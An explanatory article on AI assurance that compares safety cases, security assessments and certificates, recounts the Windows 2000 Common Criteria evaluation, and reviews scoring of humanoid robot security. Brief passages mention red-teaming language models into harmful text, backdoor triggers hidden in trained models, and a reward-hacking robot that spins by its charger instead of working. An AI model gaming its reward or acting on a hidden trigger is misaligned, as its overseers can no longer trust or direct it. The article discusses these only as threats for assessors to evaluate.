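# Safety Cases, Security Assessments and Compliance Certificates for AI Systems

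## What safety cases, security assessments and compliance certificates each claim

AI assurance is the work of measuring and checking an AI system so that other people have grounds to trust it. Developers and companies that deploy AI do some of this work themselves, and outside firms sell the rest. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), counted over 524 companies in the British market and valued it at about £1.01 billion for 2024.

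A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A security assessment is an examination of a system for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, based on a stated threat model (a description of who might attack and how). A compliance certificate is a third party's statement that a named object met named requirements, within a stated scope and period. An accountable person or authority makes the separate acceptance decision that puts a system into use, and may have read all three documents beforehand or none.

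People easily confuse safety cases, security assessments and compliance certificates, partly because different specialists produce them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns AI in US defence, describes the safety, security, legal and performance perspectives as often "stovepiped", or kept apart. A buyer who hears only that a system passed its assessment cannot tell whether it was assessed for safety, security or compliance.

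### Claims, arguments and evidence

A much-cited definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056 describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its equipment projects, reproduces this definition. The safety case is the whole body of material, while the safety case report, which officials sign, is a shorter summary of it at one point in time.

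*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks the definition of a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, the objective is to keep the annual probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers who can access the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A safety case must reach a conclusion about the outcome, so it isn't enough for the developer to show that the design follows a standard or that the testers used the best available techniques.

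Engineers often lay out the reasoning in a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the two. Suppose a developer claims that a language model cannot help a novice break into a company's network, and the evidence is that the model failed all forty hacking tasks that testers gave it. The results show only that the model failed those forty tasks, so the argument has to establish that the tasks were no harder than a real break-in and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability.

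The ASEMS guidance ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, where the evidence already contains the conclusion, come first. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come second, and arguments that rest on expert judgement or custom come last. AI developers can seldom offer deductive arguments. As Lee and colleagues point out, nobody writes a large model's behaviour line by line to a specification. Developers discover its capabilities after training, so their reasoning tends to be inductive and statistical.

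Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with rule-based assurance. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant that a product followed specific design rules, so a company could comply without looking for hazards the rules missed. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively.

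*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first British adoption of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Railways followed after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The latest addition is high-rise housing, after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In each industry the regulator now sets a goal and leaves the means to the developer or operator, who knows the system best and can change methods faster than a committee can rewrite a standard. The Ministry of Defence made the same change in January 2005, when the third issue of its standard stopped mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments (Hamilton, *A New Concept in Defence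 Safety Standards*).

This freedom shifts work onto whoever has to read the argument. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that robust evidence that they work is lacking. They also concede that, without the right attitude, producing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. Under the ASEMS guidance, a safety case must still include evidence that the project has complied with all applicable legislation and standards, and any certificates go into the case alongside the test results.

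### Weaknesses, requirements and the decision to accept

A security assessor starts from an adversary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. It defines a *vulnerability assessment* as a systematic examination to judge whether security measures are adequate, identify deficiencies, predict how well proposed measures would work, and confirm that they work once in place.

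Security assessments usually use testing, examination and interviewing, according to IT Business Edge's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a page on the guide of the same name that Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote for NIST. The object of the assessment can be a computer or a network, but also a procedure or a person, since an attacker may find it easier to telephone the help desk than to break the encryption. The assessor always measures the object against stated security objectives. The assessor may draw these up for one system or take them from a profile, a fixed description of the threats and requirements for a class of products. Profiles are used in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating computer security.

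A clean result therefore means only that a team with particular skills, access and time looked for certain kinds of weakness and found none it could use. A better-funded team might find one, and so might the same team a year later.

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), is the international standard that sets out the reference vocabulary for certificates. It defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements "are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as any "need or expectation that is stated". The requirement can be detailed or general, and strict or lax. The work follows a fixed order. Assessors select what to examine, determine its characteristics by testing, inspection or audit, and review whether the results are adequate. Someone then decides whether the results demonstrate fulfilment and, if they do, issues a statement. Issuing the statement is called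 declaration when the supplier does it, and certification when the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

According to a note in the standard, the assurance conveyed "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Any legal force has to come from elsewhere, such as a law that creates a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat a requirement as met when a recognised standard or certificate covers it. The standard does not address the concept of compliance, according to another note. "Compliance certificate" is an everyday name, and a reader has to look up which requirements a particular certificate refers to and whether any of them are law.

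The word "decision" is also used in two senses. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means a conclusion about whether someone has demonstrated that the requirements are fulfilled. An acceptance decision is a different act, and NIST's entry for *security authorization to operate* is a good model of it. A senior federal official authorises the operation of a system and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official accepts residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

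Equipment can be accepted even when its safety case concludes that it is "not safe enough". The ASEMS guidance treats that as a valid conclusion and leaves the decision to use the equipment with the duty holder, the person answerable for operating it. If a specific risk remains unacceptable after every practicable reduction, it is referred to senior officers, who may accept it in writing, for example out of military necessity. A project remains responsible for safety even when it obeys its regulator.

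### Which way the harm runs

Some languages use a single word for safety and security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates them by the direction of harm. Safety work aims to keep a system from harming the people, property and natural environment around it. Security work protects the system from its surroundings, often from a hostile person, and is concerned with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The paper is dated March 2023 and carries the name of the security firm Trail of Bits, but it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

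Khlaaf's practical complaint is that AI developers borrowed security tools to answer safety questions. Scores for ranking software vulnerabilities, for example, measure how severe and how likely a vulnerability is, but give little idea of how much harm a working model might do to its users. Her other example is red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI companies came to use the word for probing a language model until it produces harmful text, which Khlaaf would rather call boundary testing or stress testing. The term now commonly covers any exercise in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail, so it includes both uses. Her objection still matters, because a company that reports "red-teaming" may lead readers to believe it can detect and respond to attacks when nobody has tested whether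 it can.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead distinguishes safety from security by intent, assigning unintentional harm to safety and deliberate harm to security. The two methods often agree, but they differ when a person persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. This is a security problem by intent, since someone means harm, but a safety problem by direction, since the harm runs from the system to the world. A flood in a data centre is a safety problem by intent, since nobody meant it to happen, but a security problem by direction, since the surroundings have damaged the system. Direction seems the better guide for reading an assurance document, because the document's scope normally shows what the examiners set out to protect. Intent matters when estimating how likely an event is, because attackers choose when to act, whereas accidents occur with some frequency.

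Safety and security overlap. Khlaaf allows that a threat (a possible hostile action against the system) can count as one kind of hazard (any condition that can lead to harm), so threat modelling fits inside a wider safety analysis. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) examines the same overlap through the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. If an engineer challenges an "*anquan* claim", readers must guess from the context whether the problem is in the hazard analysis and its failure assumptions or in the threat model and access controls. The paper also describes how a security threat can defeat a previously sound safety claim.

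### The three claims in notation

Write C for the operating context (the users, tasks, environment and controls for which someone makes a claim) and X for the object under examination. The three favourable results then look like this:

- Safety case: for every hazard h in H(C), r(h, C) < T
- Security assessment: F(X, A, W) = ∅
- Certificate: M(X, R, D)

H(C) is the list of hazards that the analysts identified in context C, r(h, C) is the residual risk from hazard h in that context, and T is the level of risk that the responsible people tolerate. F(X, A, W) is the set of weaknesses in X, of the kinds on list W, that attackers of strength A found and could exploit, and ∅ is the empty set. M(X, R, D) means that object X met requirements R on date D.

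Each line covers less than it may seem to. H(C) contains only the hazards the analysts thought of. F contains only what the attackers found, which may not be everything that was there. M is a statement about the past. The quantity r is also hard to obtain. Khlaaf treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability and its severity, and calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

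A single possible situation in which one statement is true and another is false proves that the first does not imply the second. Among three statements there are six possible implications, and three situations are enough to refute them all if a different statement is false in each and the other two are true.

### An invented example: a drug pump

This example is invented, but similar systems appear in research. For example, Habli and colleagues discuss a learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. In our example, an AI controller reads a patient's blood pressure every minute and sets how fast a pump delivers a drug that raises blood pressure. The context C is an adult intensive-care ward with one nurse for every two patients. The tolerated level T is one harmful overdose per 100,000 hours of treatment.

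The first example is a failure that falls under the safety case. When nurses turn a patient in bed, the pressure sensor shifts and briefly reads low, and the controller sometimes raises the dose in response. Nurses turn each patient every four hours, or 25,000 times in 100,000 hours. The controller wrongly raises the dose after one turn in 500, which makes 50 wrong increases. Nurses catch nine in ten of these, so five get through. This exceeds the claimed limit of one, so the safety claim is false.

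The security team could miss this because no attacker is involved. The certifier could also miss it, because the pump meets the requirement in R to deliver the commanded rate to within 5%, even when that rate is wrong. Suppose the supplier makes the controller hold the rate steady for five minutes after each turn, and this prevents 19 of every 20 wrong increases. That leaves 2.5 wrong increases, of which the nurses miss 0.25 on average, so the claim holds for this hazard.

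The safety claim and the certificate can also be true when the security claim is false. Suppose the attackers have ten days and access to the hospital's network, but not to the pump. They find a maintenance connection without a password, through which they can read the dosing record of every patient on the ward but cannot alter anything. The safety analysts could disregard this connection because the hazard list covers physical injury and no dose has changed. The requirements in R do not mention the connection.

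For the remaining situation, suppose R requires the pump to keep a log of every rate change for 30 days, but a software update has cut this to 24 hours. A certifier who checks the log against the rule finds the fault and refuses the certificate. The pump could still pass the other two examinations, because no identified hazard depends on the log and no attacker gains from its absence. The hospital would notice the fault only after an accident, when investigators needed the pump's records from the previous week.

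These situations refute all six implications. They also show something stronger: no two of the claims, taken together, imply the third.

Although the claims are logically independent, a result about one can affect the evidence for another. If the security assessment had found that attackers could write through the maintenance connection as well as read, they could change a patient's recorded weight from 60 to 160 kilograms. The controller, which scales the dose by weight, would then give far too much. The safety analysts had listed a wrong weight as a hazard, but they estimated its likelihood from the rate of typing errors, which doesn't show how often someone would enter a wrong weight on purpose. The security finding would therefore weaken the evidence for the safety claim, and the analysts would have to close the connection or redo the estimate. If the test had found no weakness that the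 same attackers could exploit, it would have supported the safety claim, but only as one piece of evidence about one hazard.

The hospital's medical director may still reject the pump even when all three documents are favourable. The figure of nine catches in ten came from a ward with one nurse for every two patients. At night the director's ward has one nurse for every four, and nobody has measured the catch rate at that staffing level. Khlaaf similarly argues that a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather is not necessarily safe on city streets or in bad weather.

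### Five points of comparison

Readers can compare assurance documents by asking five questions about each: what someone examined, what they asked about it, what counted as a pass, who decides and on what basis, and when the result lapses. For the invented pump, the answers are as follows.

| | Safety case | Security assessment | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Controller, pump, staff and ward together | Controller and its network connections | Named pump model and software version |
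| Question asked | Can it injure a patient on this ward? | Can these attackers exploit it? | Does it meet R? |
| Pass criterion | Every identified hazard below T | No exploitable weakness on list W found | Every requirement in R met |
| Who decides | A reviewer judges the argument; the medical director accepts the risk | The testers report; the supplier and hospital judge the findings | The certification body decides whether to issue |
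| When the result lapses | When the ward, staffing or software changes, or new evidence contradicts the argument | When the software or network changes, or attackers learn new methods | On expiry or withdrawal; it never covered other versions |

The arrangements summarised in the fourth row vary the most. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator receives it. Sometimes the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. When one company fills all three roles, a favourable conclusion provides less assurance, even if the company followed the procedure at each step.

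Readers often forget that these claims can lapse. Under the ASEMS guidance, project staff should revise a safety case after an accident, after a change in the operating environment or the equipment's role, and when use goes beyond the original design intent. They should also keep trying to refute it while the equipment is in service. Buhl and colleagues set similar limits in their sketch of a frontier AI safety case. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer must prepare a new case. For certificates, the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes surveillance, in which assessors repeat some of the checks to keep the statement valid, and suspension and withdrawal, which apply when the certified object no longer meets the requirements.

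All of these arrangements depend on somebody noticing the change. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications run on a language model that another company maintains and can update without notice. If a hospital's controller depended on such a model, an overnight update could leave the hospital with a safety case, a test report and a certificate for a system it no longer runs.

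## Protection profiles, from Windows 2000 to AI systems

The Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating computer security, is published as the standard ISO/IEC 15408. Each certificate has supporting documents that specify the product's version, configuration, requirements and intended operating environment, so a buyer can look up what the evaluators examined. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) recounts that six governments (the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands) created the scheme in 1994 to merge three older sets of criteria. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had agreed to recognise each other's certificates, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them.

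The standard's fifth edition came out in May 2026. Its first part, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), mainly revises terminology, clarifies the rules for claiming conformance and combining profiles, and corrects mistakes. The basic steps of an evaluation remain the same.

### From profile to certificate

An evaluation usually starts from a protection profile, which sets out the security requirements for a class of products such as operating systems, databases or smart cards. A group of users usually writes it, without reference to any one manufacturer's design. It begins by describing a security problem in three parts. Threats are hostile actions, such as intercepting the product's communications. Organisational security policies are rules that the owner imposes, such as archiving audit logs every seven days. Assumptions are facts about the surroundings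 that evaluators take as given, for instance that the product is in a locked room and trained people operate it.

The profile then divides the solution between the product and its environment. The product might have to keep files confidential in transit, while the owner has to train the staff. Evaluators test the product's share and assume the owner does the rest.

Two kinds of requirement follow. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, and the standard sorts them into eleven classes, including audit, cryptographic support and user data protection. Assurance requirements describe the work that developers and evaluators must do to justify confidence in those functions. They fall into eight classes, including development, tests and vulnerability assessment. The standard also offers ready-made packages of assurance requirements called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1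 to EAL7. Higher levels require a more thorough examination. Sun and colleagues warn that the level does not measure how secure a product is, because two products at the same level may have quite different security functions.

The manufacturer writes the next document, the security target, which describes how one particular product meets its requirements. It also defines the target of evaluation, the part of the product or system that the evaluators examine. A security target can claim conformance to one or more protection profiles, or to none. The United States later came to accept an evaluation only if the product strictly conformed to an approved profile, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019).

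A private laboratory checks the developer's evidence against the security target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. It grades this search by attack potential, a rating of the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack needs. A government body oversees the laboratories, and a certification authority issues the certificate.

The certificate has the form M(X, R, D). Because the requirements R include a vulnerability analysis, it also contains the security result that evaluators acting as attackers of a stated strength found no weakness they could exploit. Ferreira and colleagues see a weakness in letting the manufacturer choose the laboratory. Critics say the manufacturer may prefer one that is cheap, quick or less thorough.

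### The Windows 2000 evaluation

Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 on 25 October 2002. SAIC evaluated the product, and validators from the Aerospace Corporation monitored the work for the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American oversight body. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluation covered Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch.

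SAIC's evaluators installed Windows 2000 in five configurations, from a domain controller to a stand-alone workstation, and ran Microsoft's full automated test suite on each. They also wrote their own tests, partly for areas where they thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate. They concluded that the two sets of tests together addressed all the security functions.

The profile was the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency derived from the C2 class of an American defence standard of December 1985. A conforming product identifies its users, keeps an audit log and provides discretionary access control, under which users decide who else may open their files.

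The NSA named no explicit threats in the profile. It derived the objectives from three policies: only authorised users may access the system, they may access only the information they need to know, and they are accountable for their actions. The NSA also made many assumptions about the system's environment. The table lists four of them, each with an invented case in which it fails.

| Assumption in the profile | A case in which it fails |
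|---|---|
| Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment | An employee runs a password-guessing program to open a colleague's files |
| Administrators are competent, careful and not hostile | An administrator ignores the guidance and leaves a default password in place |
| Every connected system has the same management and security policy | A company connects its server to the internet |
| The equipment stands in rooms with controlled access | A salesman takes a laptop on a train |

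The NSA described the profile as appropriate against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, but not against determined, well-funded attackers. If its assumptions hold, a conforming product provides effective protection of the kind the profile describes. When a company connects its server to the internet, the third assumption is false, so the certificate, though still accurate, gives the company no assurance about that server.

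The evaluation also covered only part of Windows 2000. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that the evaluators left out e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions, Terminal Services (which let people use the computer remotely) and the component that issues digital certificates. The certificate applied only to named Compaq and Dell computers, and only while they were configured exactly as the 121-page security target specified. The magazine concluded that Windows 2000 was "securable", which is a weaker claim than "secure".

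Even a fixed profile needed interpretation. NSA had included two ways of selecting audit events, one before recording and one afterwards. A strict reading required both, but Windows 2000 had only the second. NIAP ruled that NSA had meant either to be enough, and that the standard's format had no way to express "either/or". NIAP also ruled on a requirement to test the underlying machine on which the security functions depend. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that it did not apply because they had included the hardware in the target of evaluation, leaving no separate machine underneath. NIAP agreed after considerable discussion.

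NIAP's validators also wrote that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the security controls, whereas NSA had assumed that users cooperate. A buyer worried about dishonest staff could reach opposite conclusions from the two documents.

### The dispute over EAL4

Microsoft presented the certificate as a success over its competitors. Mike Nash, the vice president in charge of its security business, said in an interview published by Microsoft that Windows 2000 had the highest level of evaluation with the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system. Sun's Solaris 8 had already reached EAL4 in November 2000, according to a table in the Redmond Channel Partner article.

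Jonathan Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, thought the certificate confirmed how weak Windows security was. His essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, appeared on 5 December 2002 in RISKS Digest, an online forum on the dangers of computers. It made one argument about the profile and another about the assurance level.

An evaluation level means nothing until the reader knows which requirements the product was evaluated against. Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to that customer. He translates the profile's assumptions into advice for Windows users not to connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail, or install software unless they trust its developer completely. Even a thorough evaluation against such requirements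 gives the buyer good reason to believe only that the product meets an inadequate standard. Shapiro acknowledges that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial systems like Linux were no better in this respect.

A month earlier, Shapiro (2002) had criticised the profile's wording in a mailing-list message, *Windows 2000 declared secure*. NSA describes the profile as suitable for "a moderate level of risk", and he called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He blamed a kind of "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who feared that people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

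Shapiro's argument about the level was that EAL4 evaluators review design documents and inspect essentially no code. He compared them to an auditor who checks that the paperwork is present but doesn't check the numbers. This is the weaker argument, because the evaluation manual, quoted in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004), requires EAL4 evaluators to examine "a subset of the implementation", meaning some of the code. They choose the sample size and examine more code if the sample raises concerns.

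The certificate's requirements support Jarvis. *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, an entry in sec-certs' database of certificates, includes both the code sample and an independent vulnerability analysis. NSA's profile required only EAL3, which involved no code sample and left the vulnerability analysis to the developer. Microsoft chose EAL4 and so submitted to more scrutiny than the profile required.

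Rick Smith, who had taken part in other evaluations, replied to Shapiro in RISKS Digest six days after the essay appeared. He liked the comparison with an audit but said Shapiro had got it wrong, because developers do have to show that their numbers are correct. They do this by testing every security requirement. For example, if a security target claims that the drapes are flameproof, somebody has to try to burn them. Smith did not think EAL4 was an especially strong result, particularly with this profile, but he did not expect a large commercial product to get a higher one.

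Jarvis agrees with Shapiro that the profile's requirements cannot protect an internet-connected system, but adds that nobody had claimed they could. The manual he quotes requires resistance only to attackers of low potential. The certificate was accurate within its stated scope, and NIAP said its report did not endorse the product. Shapiro objects to how little that scope had in common with the way most people used Windows. He did not reject the method as a whole, and in an e-mail of November 2002 he called the evaluation process "actually pretty good", though he wanted quantitative tests of the software added to it (Shapiro, 2002).

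In a note appended to Smith's reply, Peter Neumann, the moderator of RISKS Digest, argued more broadly that the organisation seeking evaluation sets the profile it has to meet. That is only partly right here, because Microsoft chose which profile to claim but NSA wrote it. Neumann's stronger argument, citing Rebecca Mercuri's thesis on electronic voting, was that even very elaborate criteria are inherently incomplete, so a product can meet all of them and still have serious vulnerabilities.

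### Extending the criteria to AI

A joint working group of ISO and IEC maintains the standard and since April 2024 has been studying how to evaluate AI-based technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) names two standards projects that have resulted from the study.

One of them, ISO/IEC 26160, adapts the existing criteria to AI functions. ISO's project page, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, describes two sets of application notes, which explain how to apply general text to a particular technology. One set covers the assurance requirements, and the other covers the steps that evaluators follow. The project may also add a class of functional requirements specific to AI. Evaluators would still work from a protection profile, a security target and a target of evaluation.

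The project started on 3 February 2026, according to *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* from DIN, the German standards body. A month later, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Recommendation* (2026) called for the editors to prepare a first working draft. ISO's page lists the project as an approved work item, newly registered and under development, so laboratories have no finished standard to apply.

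The other project, ISO/IEC 25959, concerns attack potential. It will provide a table for rating attacks on image recognition based on deep learning, as used in face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. A table made for ordinary software may rate such attacks inaccurately, because fooling a face-recognition gate with a printed pair of glasses takes different skills and equipment from breaking into the server behind it. In March 2026 the project was still a working draft, and the group was inviting experts to submit more attack scenarios.

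A third proposal is an "agnostic" protection profile, meaning one that is not tied to a particular kind of machine-learning system. Its developers were due to present it in Rome on 1 October 2026, in the talk *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (International Common Criteria Conference, 2026). The profile is modular, so evaluators can presumably add requirements for particular technologies to a common base. The presenters want it to fit the EU's AI Act, though the legal effect of a European cybersecurity certificate is a separate matter. The abstract mentions neither a certification of the profile nor any product evaluated against it.

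According to the presenters, evaluators currently concentrate on exploiting the model itself. They propose instead to apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, prEN 18282. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are one of these assets, testers would try to steal or alter the file that holds them. Laboratories already know how to do this. But a system could keep its weights secure and still have a model that outsiders can easily prompt into producing harmful answers, so the evaluation's value depends heavily on how far the profile also covers those answers.

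### What is hard to fix in a learned system

Suppose a company wants a certificate for an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about internal documents. The company rents the language model, which runs in the supplier's data centre, and adds written instructions, an index of its documents and a filter that blocks unsuitable answers. Someone has to decide which of these parts belong to the target of evaluation.

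The working group treats this boundary as an open problem. It is running a separate study of cases, including AI and cloud services, that do not or might not fit the standard's idea of an IT product on the owner's premises. The group is considering remedies that include redefining the target of evaluation and widening the definition of an IT product. In March 2026 it extended the study by six months.

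The choice of boundary affects which requirements apply, as the Windows ruling about hardware showed. The laboratory has to test the assistant's filter if it is inside the target of evaluation. If the filter is outside, the certificate depends on the assumption that it works, and no longer applies when a customer switches it off. The same choice arises for the supplier's model, but the supplier may refuse to show a laboratory how it trained the model. The 2026 edition has rules for building an evaluation out of separately evaluated parts, which may help if the supplier has its model evaluated first.

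Updates were already awkward in 2002 because the Windows certificate was tied to one service pack and one patch. Microsoft partly solved this by having its process for fixing flaws evaluated too. Redmond Channel Partner's writer took this to mean that Microsoft would not need a new evaluation after every security patch. That is plausible for conventional software, because an engineer can trace which parts of the system use a patched component, such as the Network Connection Manager, which the patch in the certified configuration fixed.

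Further training of a language model can change all of its weights. An update meant to make the assistant's summaries shorter might also make it more likely to reveal a confidential paragraph, and nobody could detect this by comparing the old and new weights. Certifying the supplier's update process would therefore give less assurance than it gave for Windows. The evaluators would have to repeat their tests on the new model, or the profile would have to specify which changes invalidate the certificate.

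The third difficulty is that nobody can write down everything the model should do. Conventional software has this problem too. Smith observed that only a tiny fraction of what people rely on Windows to do can be modelled mathematically, and that people won't stop using word processors because "undo" hasn't been proved correct. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators deal with this by examining only the security functions, which in Windows 2000 were distinct enough to list and test. In a language model, the same weights produce both summaries and refusals, so evaluators have no separate security function to examine.

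Suppose the company has 200 employees and 10,000 documents, with a list of who may open what. A program can check the access control for all two million combinations of employee and document. Now suppose the model must never reveal a salary to the wrong person. The possible questions are endless, so the evaluators test 1,000 drawn at random from real use and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, they would still see no failure about one time in twenty, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. At 20,000 questions a day, that rate means 60 disclosures daily. An attacker would succeed more often, because he does not choose his questions at random.

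ISO warns in the introduction to the 2026 edition that unsuitable evaluation methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can make the results meaningless. For an assistant like this one, profile writers can avoid part of this problem by requiring that the model receive only documents the user is allowed to open, rather than requiring that it keep salaries secret. Evaluators can test that rule completely, and it holds however badly the model behaves. This approach does not work when the danger lies in what the model learned during training, such as how to make a poison, because there is no document to withhold.

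## Security scores for humanoid robots and AI agents

A Common Criteria evaluation either results in a certificate or doesn't, but other assessors give each system a numerical score. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) scored the cybersecurity of three humanoid robots. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, received 79.5%. Unitree's G1 EDU, a model for research and teaching, received 48.9%, and SoftBank's Pepper, a social robot that talks to visitors, received 39.9%.

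The profile here is a fixed list of attacks and defences for humanoid robots as a class. Surve and colleagues checked each robot against it using public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario. They report no tests on the robots themselves. The percentages therefore describe documented defences, unlike red-team success rates, which come from attacking a system.

### Seven layers, 39 attacks and 35 defences

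To build the list, Surve and colleagues searched four databases for research on robot security from 2015 to 2025. They found 530 papers and kept 89, from which they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers, adapting a model that divides computer networking into levels.

| Layer | What it covers | One attack | One defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power and structure | Installing malicious firmware through a debugging port | Start-up checks that block unsigned firmware |
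| Sensing and perception | Cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors | Light pulses that create false obstacles | Comparing readings from several sensors |
| Data processing | Real-time control loops | Delaying the calculations that keep the robot balanced | Blocking commands that arrive late |
| Middleware | Messages between components | Sending commands from an impostor component | Authenticating each sender |
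| Decision-making | Planning and learned behaviour | Hiding a trigger in a trained model | Rejecting actions outside a safety margin |
| Application | Task scripts, remote control and updates | Taking control through an interface without a password | Restricting who can send which commands |
| Social interface | Speech, gesture and trust | Voice commands too high-pitched for people to hear | Filtering the microphone signal |

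Eleven of the 39 attacks belong to the decision-making layer. One is reward hacking, in which a robot finds an unintended way to earn its reward. Surve and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for staying active near its charger, so it spins on the spot and does no housework. In safety engineering, this behaviour is a hazard rather than a threat because nobody has attacked the robot.

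Much of the survey's evidence comes from other machines. Researchers have crashed a drone by weakening its 3D-printed propeller and have altered the movements of industrial arms. Surve and colleagues infer that humanoids with similar parts face similar attacks. This is a reasonable way to show that an attack is possible, but a poor basis for estimating how often attacks will happen. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that no major public cyberattack on a humanoid had occurred when they wrote.

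### From attacks to a percentage

The RISK-MAP scoring method first calculates each attack's severity by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both between 0 and 1. An impact of 0.2 means minor disruption, 0.8 means risk to people or property, and 1.0 means catastrophic failure with severe safety consequences. The method excludes attacks that cannot apply to a particular robot.

The assessors then fill in a matrix with 39 rows and 35 columns. Each of its 1,365 cells holds a number for how well one defence would counter one attack, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete block. A separate number records how fully the robot's maker has implemented each defence. In symbols:

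- Severity of attack i: w(i) = likelihood(i) × impact(i)
- Effective cover from defence j: e(i, j) = capability(i, j) × implementation(j)
- Total cover against attack i: k(i) = 1 − [1 − e(i, 1)] × [1 − e(i, 2)] × … × [1 − e(i, 35)]
- Score: 100 × Σ w(i)k(i) / Σ w(i), summed over the attacks that apply

Suppose two defences apply to an attack, and the maker has half implemented each. Their capabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, so their effective cover is 0.375 and 0.25. Together they cover 1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.25), or about 53% of the attack.

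The multiplication assumes that defences fail independently, so it can overrate a robot with many weak defences. If ten defences each have a capability of 0.25 and are half implemented, each has an effective cover of only 0.125, but the formula gives a combined cover of 74%. If all ten depend on the same signing key, an attacker who steals it may defeat them all at once.

Averaging can also hide a gap. If twenty equally severe attacks apply to a robot, and its defences cover 84% of nineteen and none of the twentieth, its score is still about 80%. Surve and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate separate scores for the seven layers. They also trace how an attack could spread from one layer to another, multiplying the strength of each link by the attack's weight and the gaps in the robot's defences. In their examples, Digit has a residual risk of 0.113 on its path from data processing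 through decision-making to the application layer, while Pepper has 0.078 on a path that starts with its sensors. Digit's residual risk is higher in these examples even though it also has the higher overall score.

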